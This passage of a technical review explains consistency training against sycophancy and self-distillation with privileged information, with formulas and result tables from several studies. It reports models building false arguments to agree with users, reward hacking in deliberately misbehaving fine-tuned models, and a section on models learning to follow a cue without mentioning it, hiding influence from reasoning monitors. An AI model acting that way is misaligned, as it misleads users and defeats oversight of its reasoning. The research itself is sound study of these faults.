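This shortcut is easier to correct than a reliance on grass in photographs. A program can add or remove an opinion by editing one sentence, without crowd workers or an image generator, and the model often gives the right answer when the prompt doesn't suggest a different one.

### One question with and without the cue

In one multiple-choice question, a body's momentum doubles because its speed increases. The options are that its kinetic energy (A) increases but less than doubles, (B) doubles, (C) more than doubles or (D) depends on factors not stated. The speed must have doubled, which quadruples the energy, so the answer is C.

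Suppose a model gives answer C a probability of 90% and answer B a probability of 4%. When the user adds "I think the answer is B" to the prompt, C falls to 35% and B rises to 60%. Consistency training doesn't require labels for the correct answers. It takes the model's answer to the question alone, most likely a short derivation ending in C, and trains the model to write the same text when the prompt includes the user's opinion.

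Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, 2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b this question with a cue that favoured D. Before any consistency training, the model worked through the physics correctly and reached C, then invented an argument for D because the user had asked for one.

### Bias-Augmented Consistency Training

The simplest version of the method is Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The original model, with parameters θ₀, writes an answer y to the clean prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes that answer more likely after the prompt with the cue:

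$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_{\text{cue}},y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here π is the model's probability for each token. In the physics example, the final letter C contributes 1.05 to the loss when its probability is 35% and 0.11 when it is 90%. Averaged over many sampled answers, the loss is a constant plus the forward KL divergence from the original model's distribution on the clean prompt to the student's distribution on the prompt with the cue. The loss is lowest when these two distributions are identical.

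Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 pairs of prompts and answers, half of them with written reasoning. The cue was an answer suggested by the user, worded in 64 ways and placed at varying points in the prompt. They chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes right and gave no information about the target answer. If the suggestion were always wrong, the model could learn a new shortcut of ruling out whatever the user proposed.

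As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on clean prompts with the same kind of clean answers. Any improvement in the control comes from further training on the model's own text, not from the pairing of prompts. Both training sets also included 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own responses, to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

The main measure, the biased reasoning rate, is the share of questions on which the model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it, minus the share on which it picks that answer without the cue. The test questions came from datasets not used in training. For "Are you sure?" and option order, the table instead gives the share of answers that changed.

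| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black square that marked the right answer in earlier examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
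| Bets judged by how they turned out | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT cut the effect of the trained cue by 86% (20 points) and the average effect of the other cues by 37% (16 points). The control cut them by 7 and 5 points, so most of the improvement comes from pairing prompts that contain the cue with the model's answers to the same prompts without it.

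Varying the training cue helped, as variety in human edits did for text classifiers. With a single phrasing of the suggestion, the reduction on untrained cues was 20%, compared with 37% for varied phrasings. The results for individual cues follow no obvious pattern. The black square has little in common with a user's opinion, yet its effect fell by more than half. An argument for the wrong answer still swayed the model, perhaps because the model copied its faulty steps. Training on suggestions did not reduce the effect of option order, a cue that cannot be removed from the prompt because a list must have some order.

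BCT did not make the model more consistent in general. Chua and colleagues asked a set of questions in ten wordings each, and the answers varied slightly more after training than before, for both BCT and the control.

### Why no correct labels are needed

The model generates its own training targets, so people only have to judge that the cue should not affect the answer. They make this judgement once for a whole class of prompts, whereas the crowd workers who edited film reviews made it separately for each review.

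Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is useful where people can't easily check answers. Chua and colleagues read 971 of the models' responses to MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. In 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses, the reasoning was coherent and supported the answer that the cue suggested. A rater who did not know the subject could easily approve such a response. BCT lowered the share to 15.1%.

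However, the model also learns from its mistakes on clean prompts. GPT-3.5 answered 62.9% of the clean test questions correctly. If the training questions were equally hard, 37.1% of the targets would be wrong. A student that completely ignored the cue would still be right only 62.9% of the time.

How strongly training reinforces a mistake depends on how the targets are chosen. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time on a clean prompt. If the targets are sampled, as Chua and colleagues did, about 60% of them are wrong and the model's error rate should stay about the same. If the target is always the model's most likely answer, every target is wrong, and training pushes the error rate towards 100%. For their baseline version of BCT, Han and colleagues used the most likely answer to each question as the target for every variant of the cue.

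### Matching activations instead of answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that trains the model's internal activations instead. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) uses the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model updates for every token. With h for these activations at token position t and layer l, the loss is

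$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{cue}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\right\|^2$$

Training moves the first term towards the second, which stays fixed. The two prompts differ in length, so the method compares only the tokens they share at the end. If the user's opinion comes before the question, these tokens include the whole question. Their activations still differ between the prompts because in one of them the model has already processed the opinion.

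A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied the activations from the clean prompt into Google's Gemma 2 2B as it processed the prompt with the cue, the model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations of a single layer raised the rate to 65%. ACT is meant to build the same effect into the model's weights.

The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of questions on which the model chose the wrong answer that the user had suggested. The second is its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. The last column shows the result of training on answers that GPT-3.5 wrote for Chua and colleagues.

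| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% / 61.0% | 36.0% / 58.6% | 38.3% / 61.6% | 38.2% / 52.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% / 76.9% | 17.6% / 77.7% | 20.0% / 78.7% | 29.7% / 77.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% / 65.9% | 26.7% / 66.5% | 26.0% / 66.0% | 36.0% / 65.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% / 81.4% | 19.9% / 83.3% | 20.5% / 82.3% | 27.0% / 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% / 90.3% | 13.3% / 87.8% | 10.8% / 89.1% | 18.6% / 66.4% |

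BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, ACT barely changed sycophancy and lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points, while BCT did somewhat better on both. BCT is also easier to use, because it doesn't require access to a model's activations.

Neither method removed the shortcut. After BCT, Gemma 3 27B chose the wrong answer the user suggested 20.5% of the time. It got 17.7% of the ordinary questions wrong, so it would choose the suggested answer about 6% of the time if the suggestion had no effect and its errors were spread evenly over three wrong options.

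BCT and ACT seem to work differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart while making the answers more alike, and ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to both prompts while processing them differently.

Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which makes the model's answer to the prompt without the cue more likely and its answer with the cue less likely. This worked better than the other methods on Gemma 2 2B but nearly doubled Gemini's sycophancy, from 14.0% to 27.0%. Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so many of the answers it learned to avoid may have been good.

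### Why the targets must come from the current model

GPT-3.5's answers were poor targets for newer models. Training Gemini on them cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic. If, for example, the current model answers 90 of 100 clean questions correctly and the older one answers 63 correctly, at least 27 of the targets are wrong answers to questions the current model had right, and training on them can lower its accuracy.

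Using an older model's answers also confounds the counterfactual comparison. When the current model writes the target without seeing the cue, the target differs from its answer to the cued prompt only because of the cue. A target from another model also differs in knowledge, style and length, and the student learns those differences too. If the developer has since changed its rules for how the model should respond, training on old answers teaches the student the old rules.

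The damage from training on another model's answers probably depends on how different the two models are. In experiments on harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues trained each model on answers from its predecessor, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. MMLU accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with fresh answers from the model itself.

### Letting the student write the answer

BCT collects its targets before training and never updates them. On-Policy Consistency Training (OPCT), the method of Han and colleagues, lets the student write its own answer to the prompt with the cue at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that answer as if it followed the clean prompt. This is on-policy distillation with a teacher that has seen less than the student, the reverse of methods that show the teacher extra information. The score for a token is

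$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_{\text{cue}},y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x_{\text{clean}},y_{<t})$$

The score's average over the student's own answers is the reverse KL divergence. In the physics example, if the student writes "B", the score is ln(0.60/0.04) = 2.71, so training makes "B" less likely. If it writes "C", the score is ln(0.35/0.90) = −0.94, so training makes "C" more likely. BCT's fixed targets may never contain a mistake like "B" to correct.

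The researchers trained three models on 14,222 pairs of prompts and tested them on 6,000 prompts built from other questions.

| Model | Chose the suggested wrong answer: untrained / BCT / OPCT | Biased reasoning rate: untrained / BCT / OPCT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% / 12.9% / 8.6% | 10.3% / 6.6% / 2.5% |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% / 12.0% / 8.9% | 13.3% / 6.6% / 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% / 8.7% / 6.7% | 5.6% / 3.3% / 1.2% |

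The second column shows that little sycophancy remained. After OPCT, Qwen3-8B chose the suggested wrong answer 8.6% of the time, but it would have chosen that answer 6.1% of the time even without the suggestion.

OPCT also preserved other abilities better. On three benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction following, BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original. However, OPCT takes much more computation. Three OPCT runs on sycophancy took about 48 hours in total, while six BCT runs took about 2.5 hours.

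Part of OPCT's advantage may come from using more text, since the student wrote four answers for every prompt, whereas BCT had one target per question. The test was also narrower than that of Chua and colleagues. Every cue was a statement or question about which answer was right, so the results don't show whether OPCT reduces the effect of cues such as the black square. Both methods can also make models better at refusing disguised harmful requests, but this sometimes considerably reduces their helpfulness or other abilities.

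### Following a cue without mentioning it

A model that writes out its reasoning may mention the user's opinion before going along with it, so a person or a monitoring program can notice. BCT's targets never mention the opinion, because the model wrote them without seeing it. The loss therefore discourages mentioning the opinion as well as following it, and a student could learn to stop mentioning the opinion while still following it.

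Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, looked for this effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. They trained both models on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on very hard exam questions with six kinds of cue. They counted how often responses mentioned the cue, using only questions where adding it had switched the answer to the suggested one. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often, both for the trained cue and on average across the other five. A control trained on clean prompts stayed close to the original models.

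The decline could partly reflect which switched answers remained after training. Suppose the cue switches 100 answers and the model mentions it in 50 of them. If training prevents 40 of those 50 switches and 10 of the others, the share that mention the cue falls from 50% to 20%, even though the model still mentions it in every remaining case where it did before. Some switches are also due to chance, since the researchers sampled only one answer per prompt, and a model has no reason to mention a cue that didn't influence it. This explanation fits gpt-oss-20b less well, because its average rate of switching on the five untrained cues did not fall significantly after BCT, but its rate of mentioning them did.

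The same pressure exists in OPCT, because a teacher that hasn't seen the user's opinion gives a very low probability to any sentence about it. The trained model can still write such sentences, though. In Han and colleagues' example for the physics question, the OPCT-trained model noted that the user wanted an argument for D, said D was wrong and answered C.

Imran and colleagues propose training only the choice of answer and leaving the rest of the text free. Their method, rate matching, samples N answers to each prompt and calculates p, the share that choose the suggested option. Each answer to the prompt with the cue then earns a reward:

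$$r_i=-(p_{\text{cue}}-p_{\text{clean}})(T_i-p_{\text{cue}})$$

Here T is 1 if the answer follows the suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. If the model chooses the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, an answer that follows the suggestion gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Reinforcement learning therefore makes answers that don't follow the suggestion more likely. Once the rates with and without the cue match, every reward is zero. Mentioning the user's opinion has no direct effect on the reward.

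Rate matching reduced the influence of the trained cue less than BCT did. On untrained cues, the two methods performed about equally for Llama, but only rate matching helped gpt-oss-20b. BCT made that model worse when the prompt presented a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply. After rate matching, the models mentioned untrained cues at least about as often as before, but gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less often.

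The method used only 64 training questions, compared with the 2,000 or more that BCT needed, but it sampled 128 answers to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in all. It also doesn't require a clean prompt, so in principle it could match a model's answers across different orders of the options, which BCT can't do. The experiments did not test this.

### Models that already misbehave

Consistency training extends a model's behaviour on clean prompts to prompts with the misleading cue, so it relies on that behaviour being good. For their safety experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts the model already handled well without the cue. Africa and Mani instead applied seven kinds of consistency training to models they had first fine-tuned to misbehave.

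In the models fine-tuned to confirm users' arithmetic, ACT raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by an average of 10.0 points and reduced it in 7 of 20 runs, a split that could be due to chance. ACT lowered reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 points, and BCT lowered it by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a stable habit that consistency training reinforces, whereas reward hacking takes many forms and is easier to disrupt.

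They attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. A normal model usually answers a clean prompt without sycophancy, but their starting models were so sycophantic that even the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. It is unclear how this happens, because their sample clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no user's answer to agree with. A model trained only to confirm users' answers might still reply with praise instead of a calculation.

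The other five methods train a model on its own answers after selecting, scoring or revising them, without removing a cue. On average, they raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama base models, which have not been trained on human preferences, and had almost no effect on it in the versions that have been. The risk of increasing sycophancy therefore seems greatest when developers apply consistency training early, before addressing sycophancy in another way.

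In one experiment with a conventional shortcut, Africa and Mani trained models on restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with certain ratings, then reversed the association in the test. The five methods that remove no cue helped in half the runs and hurt in the other half. This is expected because nothing in those methods identifies the word as irrelevant. BCT reduced the fault by 13.2 points on average and ACT increased it by 9.5, but neither result was statistically significant.

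### When the user is right

A user's opinion can also be good evidence. Let p be the probability that the model gives the suggested option before it sees the suggestion, and let r be the probability that this user is right. With four options, and a user whose mistakes are spread evenly, the probability should become

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)(1-r)/3}$$

In the physics example, p is 0.04 for option B. If the user is right 80% of the time, the probability of B should rise to 0.33, so the model should still answer C. But if the model had given B a probability of 0.30, the same suggestion should raise it to 0.84, and ignoring the user would be a mistake. When r is 0.25, the suggestion is no better than a random pick, and the formula returns p unchanged. The suggestions in BCT's training data are of this kind, so ignoring the user is correct on those data but not with users who know the subject.

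Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues both used training prompts that always suggested a wrong answer, so r is zero. A student could then do better by treating the suggestion as evidence against the suggested option. OPCT's students show no sign of having learned this, because their biased reasoning rates stayed slightly above zero, which means they still leaned a little towards the user's suggestion on average.

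The clearest evidence of harm comes from Chua and colleagues, who tested their model on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after BCT, although the model's general instruction-following score did not fall. The model had apparently learned to disregard some of the user's words even when the task depended on them.

The main sycophancy tests in these studies used only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every user suggestion would score very well. Adding correct suggestions would show how much useful evidence the model had learned to ignore during training.

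## Language models taught by a copy of themselves that has seen the answer

Consistency training hides a misleading cue from the teacher. Other methods show the teacher something extra, such as a worked solution, and train the student to do as well without it. Training sets often include solutions, and seeing one can make a model far more accurate, so this seems like an easy way to get a better teacher. It can also give the student a new shortcut. The student can learn to write like a model that has seen the solution, which brings it closer to the teacher in training but doesn't make its answers correct.

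### Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), a method meant to teach models new skills from examples without losing old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate text it would not have written itself, and its other abilities often get worse. SDFT instead uses one model as both student and teacher.

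In a task such as choosing the right software tool for a user's request, the student gets only the request and writes an answer. The teacher's prompt also includes a demonstration of a good response and an instruction to answer in its own way. As in other on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores the student's tokens. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so they change slowly as the student learns.

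Zhao and colleagues independently proposed a very similar method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), and that name now covers the whole family. The original OPSD is the version with worked solutions described in the first section. Its teacher's weights stay fixed, according to Robert and Qader's August 2026 review of the field. A third version, SDPO, by Hübotter and colleagues, can use feedback instead of worked solutions, such as the error message from running the student's code.

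Shenfeld and colleagues first checked whether the informed copy was a good teacher. On ToolAlpaca, a set of tool-use tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with one. They read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found all of them valid. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

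These checks establish that the model can use a demonstration written for the problem it is given, but not that its probabilities will help a student that has no demonstration. The trained students are better evidence of whether they do.

| Accuracy | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about natural disasters in 2025 | 0% | 80% | 89% |
| Indirect questions about the same events | 0% | 80% | 98% |
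| Medical questions, reasoning model | 31.2% | 23.5% | 43.7% |

How well SDFT works depends on how well the model uses an example in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one. It also took about four times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning.

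### Why students cite a text they have not seen

Shenfeld and colleagues report that some trained students began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...", although their prompts contained no text or example. These phrases made sense only for the teacher, whose prompt did contain one. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

The training signal explains the fault. Shenfeld and colleagues show that their method can be read as reinforcement learning in which each token earns a reward:

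$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here x is the prompt, c is the demonstration and y_t is the student's token at position t. The reward is the logarithm of how many times more likely the token becomes when the demonstration is in the model's context. The formula does not measure whether the token helps solve the problem.

Suppose the demonstration raises the probability of a stock phrase, treated as one token, from 0.01 to 0.20, and raises the probability of a correct reasoning step from 0.4 to 0.8:

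$$\ln\frac{0.20}{0.01}\approx 3.00,\qquad \ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}\approx 0.69$$

The stock phrase receives more than four times as much reward as the correct step. The student rarely writes the phrase at first, which would limit its effect if training used only the tokens the student chose. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the forward KL worked best in practice, and it sums over every possible token, weighted by the teacher's probability. The phrase therefore contributes 0.20 × 3.00 = 0.60 to the loss, and the correct step contributes 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55.

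The phrase is also easier to learn than a correct step, which differs from problem to problem and which the student has to work out each time. "Based on the text" suits any demonstration, so the student can match the teacher's 0.20 without knowing what the demonstration contained.

Shenfeld and colleagues reduced the fault, without lowering accuracy, by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens of each answer. This fix, which they call heuristic, works on opening phrases, but the same signal can reward a reference to the demonstration later in the answer, where the loss still applies.

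Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, found that a few tokens provide most of the signal in mathematics too. For each token the student wrote, they measured the gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities. The gap was at least 1 nat for only 3.1% of tokens, but these accounted for 51.8% of the total. Where the gap was at least 2 nats, they let the teacher continue the text for up to 16 tokens. These continuations contained 507 explicit references to the private solution outline in the teacher's prompt and 64 recognisable attempts to correct a mistake.

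Those counts describe the teacher's text, and the student may not learn to mention the outline even if the teacher does. But they suggest that the strongest signals often come from the teacher's access to the outline, not from errors in the student's reasoning.

### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

A teacher can be right every time and still have nothing to pass on. Suppose the question is how a hidden coin has landed, and heads and tails are equally likely. The teacher has seen the coin and always answers correctly. The student sees only the question and gives "heads" a probability of q. Its average forward KL divergence from the teacher is

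$$\frac12\ln\frac1q+\frac12\ln\frac1{1-q}$$

The derivative is zero at q = 1/2, where the loss reaches its minimum of ln 2 (about 0.69). The student therefore imitates a perfect teacher best by guessing, and more examples or a larger student would not change that. If the student was already guessing, training changes nothing on average, because the examples with heads push q up as much as the examples with tails push it down.

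The remaining loss of 0.69 is the mutual information between the coin and the teacher's answer, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a general version of this result by Yang and colleagues. The student cannot fully match the teacher whenever the privileged information adds to what the question and the text so far reveal about the next token.

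Imitation can also make a student worse. Suppose the student can look at the coin before answering and does so 90% of the time. The teacher already knows the answer, so it gives looking a probability of 1%. The reward for looking is ln(0.01/0.90), or about −4.5, so training discourages it. A student that stops looking will be right only half the time, even though it has become more like a teacher that is always right.

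Robert and Qader point out that robotics researchers had already encountered this problem. Weihs and colleagues proved that imitating a teacher that acts on hidden information can lead to poor behaviour. In *Learning by Cheating*, by contrast, a driving program with only a camera learned to imitate one that was given the exact position of everything in the scene, because the student could recover most of that information from the image. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when in use.

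Unlike the coin, a mathematics problem has an answer that the question determines. But a student that can't work out the answer can't predict it any better than it could predict the coin. The question also doesn't determine which of several valid methods the reference solution uses. Training may then lead the student to memorise which answer goes with which question, as Li and colleagues warn. Memorising was the purpose of the experiment on natural disasters, since nobody can derive the effects of an earthquake from the question, but on a mathematics problem it is a shortcut that fails when the numbers change.

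### Leakage at test time

Studies disagree about whether students keep this behaviour after training. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle customer-service requests with software tools. The privileged information came from successful attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1. It was either that model's tool calls, only the tools' names, or a hint that the trained model wrote from those attempts. Words such as "hint" and "secret" became more common in the training text, but in tests without the privileged information they did not become meaningfully more common over 300 training steps.

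Du and colleagues read student models' answers to competition problems and found references to "the given solution", although the students had been shown only the questions. They don't say how many answers contained such a reference.

| | Penaloza and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Task | Customer service with tools | Competition mathematics |
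| Privileged information | Tool calls, tool names or hints | Full solutions, plans or subproblems |
| Training signal | Success at the task and the teacher's probabilities | The teacher's probabilities |
| How they looked for leakage | Searched for a fixed list of words | Read students' answers |
| Finding at test time | No meaningful rise | References to "the given solution", with no rate |

The detectors alone could explain the disagreement. Penaloza and colleagues' word list contains "hint", "secret", "privileged", "correct tool calls" and a few variants. It would not catch "the given solution" or "Based on the text", which Shenfeld and colleagues noticed. Du and colleagues give examples but no count from before training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

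The training also differed in ways that could matter. In the main method of Penaloza and colleagues, the informed copy writes the training text, and the student learns from it with a reward for completing the task, which useless phrases do not increase. In their final experiments, they also subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every listed word, but this reduced leakage in the training text only slightly. In plain OPSD, the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities.

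Counting words can also miss the more serious kind of leakage, in which a student skips a step because the teacher already knew the result, and may never use a suspicious word. Writing "the given solution" is a harmless habit if the student then solves the problem properly. Consistent with this, the penalty made the listed words rarer but had no noticeable effect on task performance.

### Losses in reasoning models

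Reasoning models, which write long derivations before answering, seem especially vulnerable to the second kind of leakage. Kaur and colleagues gave teachers privileged information about mathematics problems and measured the effect on five such models. Robert and Qader report that accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts, fell by up to a relative 17%, which would take a model from 60% to about 50%. The same kind of information helped models tuned to follow instructions.

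The cause is probably similar to what made the student stop looking at the coin. A reasoning model often writes "wait" or "maybe" before it checks a step or tries another method. A teacher that has seen the answer is less likely to write these words. If seeing the solution lowers the teacher's probability of "wait" from 0.10 to 0.01, the student's reward for writing it is −2.3. Robert and Qader cite Shen and colleagues, who found this pattern in the token signal, and Kim and colleagues, who found that students expressed less uncertainty and did worse on unfamiliar problems.

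Average scores can miss some of the damage from self-distillation. In a study of Qwen3-8B by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, also reported in the review, self-distillation raised single-attempt accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The student had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but less able to find unusual solutions.

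Du and colleagues also found losses in an instruction-tuned model. Showing the model a full solution raised the share of 725 training problems it solved at least once in eight attempts from 76.4% to 95.9%, and showing it a plan raised the share to 99.4%. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, students working without help solved 56% of the problems in eight attempts if they had been taught with full solutions or plans, and 63% if they had been taught with subproblems, compared with 66% for the original model.

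The AIME has only 30 problems, so these losses are between one and three problems. In the paper's main comparison, a student taught with OPSD and the original model both scored 66.7% on the same competition. The evidence for harm in this model is therefore weak, but the better-informed teachers clearly did not help the students.

SDFT can also improve reasoning models. It raised the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think on the medical questions in the first table by 12.5 points while shortening its answers by only 9%. Medical questions may depend more on knowledge and less on trying several approaches, in which case losing some hesitation would do less harm. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested other models with up to 128 attempts per question, and the advantage of SDFT persisted, so they did not see the narrowing that Nicolicioiu and colleagues found.

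### Choosing what the teacher sees

If a full solution tells the teacher too much, researchers can show it less, but what they leave out matters. The final answer alone is shorter than a solution and may be even less useful. Yu and colleagues compared several kinds of information with the same models and data. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, Robert and Qader report scores of 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra and 71.3 when it saw hints for each step. The teacher in that study was a stronger model, so the results may not carry over to self-distillation. In the self-distillation experiments of Kaur and colleagues, showing the final answer made little difference.

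A method called AR-OPD uses partial solutions. It calculates one set of probabilities from a teacher that has seen the first half of the solution and another from a teacher that has seen all of it. The student's target is

$$q=p_{\text{half}}+0.6\,(p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{half}})$$

Suppose the teacher assigns a number from the end of the solution a probability of 0.2 when given the first half of the solution and 0.9 when given all of it. The target is then 0.62 rather than 0.9, so training pushes the student less strongly to produce a number it has not yet derived. Robert and Qader report that this reduced shortcut events by more than 20%.

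Du and colleagues match how much of the solution the teacher sees to the student's progress. They break each solution into steps and record which steps depend on which. After the student attempts a problem, the teacher sees only the steps the student has reached and those that come directly next. On 90 problems from three competitions, students taught this way solved 62 (68.9%) in eight attempts, compared with 56 (62.2%) when the teacher saw every step. Some of the gain may come from the order of the training problems, which the method also changes.

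A critique of the student's answer can guide the teacher more precisely than a reference solution. Kara and Ersoy had a critic model copy the correct steps of the answer word for word and rewrite only the wrong ones. This critique changed the teacher's probabilities mainly at the mistakes, whereas a reference solution changes them throughout the answer, even where the student was right, because the solution may use different wording or a different method. Robert and Qader report that the critique raised average accuracy by 5.3 points more than the reference solution did. However, it requires a critic that can find the mistakes, so part of the information comes from outside the student.

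Another remedy, *Purified OPSD*, comes close to a counterfactual test. It gives one teacher the answer without the problem. If this teacher favours a token, that preference must come from the answer and not from reasoning about the problem, so the method removes that part of the signal. Robert and Qader report that students trained this way continued to express uncertainty.

Robert and Qader suggest that information given to the teacher becomes riskier the more directly it reveals the solution. The evidence for this is mixed. In the AIME test, students taught with plans did no better than those taught with full solutions. In the on-policy experiments of Penaloza and colleagues, the fullest information, tool calls with all their details, worked best for both Qwen3 models on travel planning but worst for the larger one on customer service, where it moved the teacher furthest from the student.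 A study in the next section found that showing a teacher the key evidence can also help.

### DemoPSD

Instead of changing what the teacher sees, DemoPSD changes how far the student follows it. Li and colleagues assume that a large disagreement between teacher and student is a sign that privileged information has distorted the teacher's prediction. At each position they measure the disagreement d with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence, and convert it into a weight:

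$$\alpha=2\alpha_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}-\frac12\right)$$

The weight α is zero when the two agree and rises towards a limit, α_max, as they diverge. The setting β controls how quickly it rises. The student's target is then a mixture of the teacher's probabilities π_T and the student's own, π_S:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}\propto \pi_T^{\,1-\alpha}\,\pi_S^{\,\alpha}$$

Mixing in this way multiplies the teacher's signal by 1 − α. Li and colleagues set α_max to 0.15, so the student always receives at least 85% of the teacher's signal. The average α at the end of training was between 0.033 and 0.055. DemoPSD's effect is therefore much milder than Robert and Qader's description of it as ignoring the teacher where the two models diverge too far.

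The earlier example shows a further limit. The calculation here treats all other tokens as a single alternative and sets β to 50, one of the values Li and colleagues used. The stock phrase that rose from 0.01 to 0.20 has a disagreement of 0.058, and its signal falls from 3.00 to 2.59. The correct step that rose from 0.4 to 0.8 has a larger disagreement, 0.086, so its signal falls by a slightly larger proportion, from 0.69 to 0.59. Disagreement measures how much the teacher's prediction changed, and a useful correction can change that prediction more than a stock phrase does.

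Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on multiple-choice science questions. They compared DemoPSD with SDPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards only correct final answers. The second test, GPQA, contains harder questions from outside the training data.

| Average accuracy | GRPO | SDPO | DemoPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, four sciences | 60.5% | 63.4% | 65.1% |
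| Same questions, best of 16 attempts | 75.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% |
| GPQA, three sciences | not reported | 46.5% | 54.4% |

The gains on familiar questions are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues tried several values of β in each science and reported the best score for each. With a different β, DemoPSD's accuracy in biology matched SDPO's 36.9%.

The difference is larger on GPQA, where SDPO's accuracy in chemistry fell from 40.5% to 28.6% during training, while DemoPSD finished at 41.8%. Li and colleagues treat accuracy on unfamiliar questions as a proxy for leakage, but forgetting or a narrower range of answers could also lower accuracy. They did not count references to missing solutions or test whether students skipped steps.

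Du and colleagues use a longer stretch of text to judge the teacher's signal. Where teacher and student disagree strongly, the teacher writes a few more tokens, and the student, which sees only the question, scores how surprising they are. With L for the average surprise in nats, the weight on the original token is

$$w=\frac{L}{\beta}\,e^{\,1-L/\beta}$$

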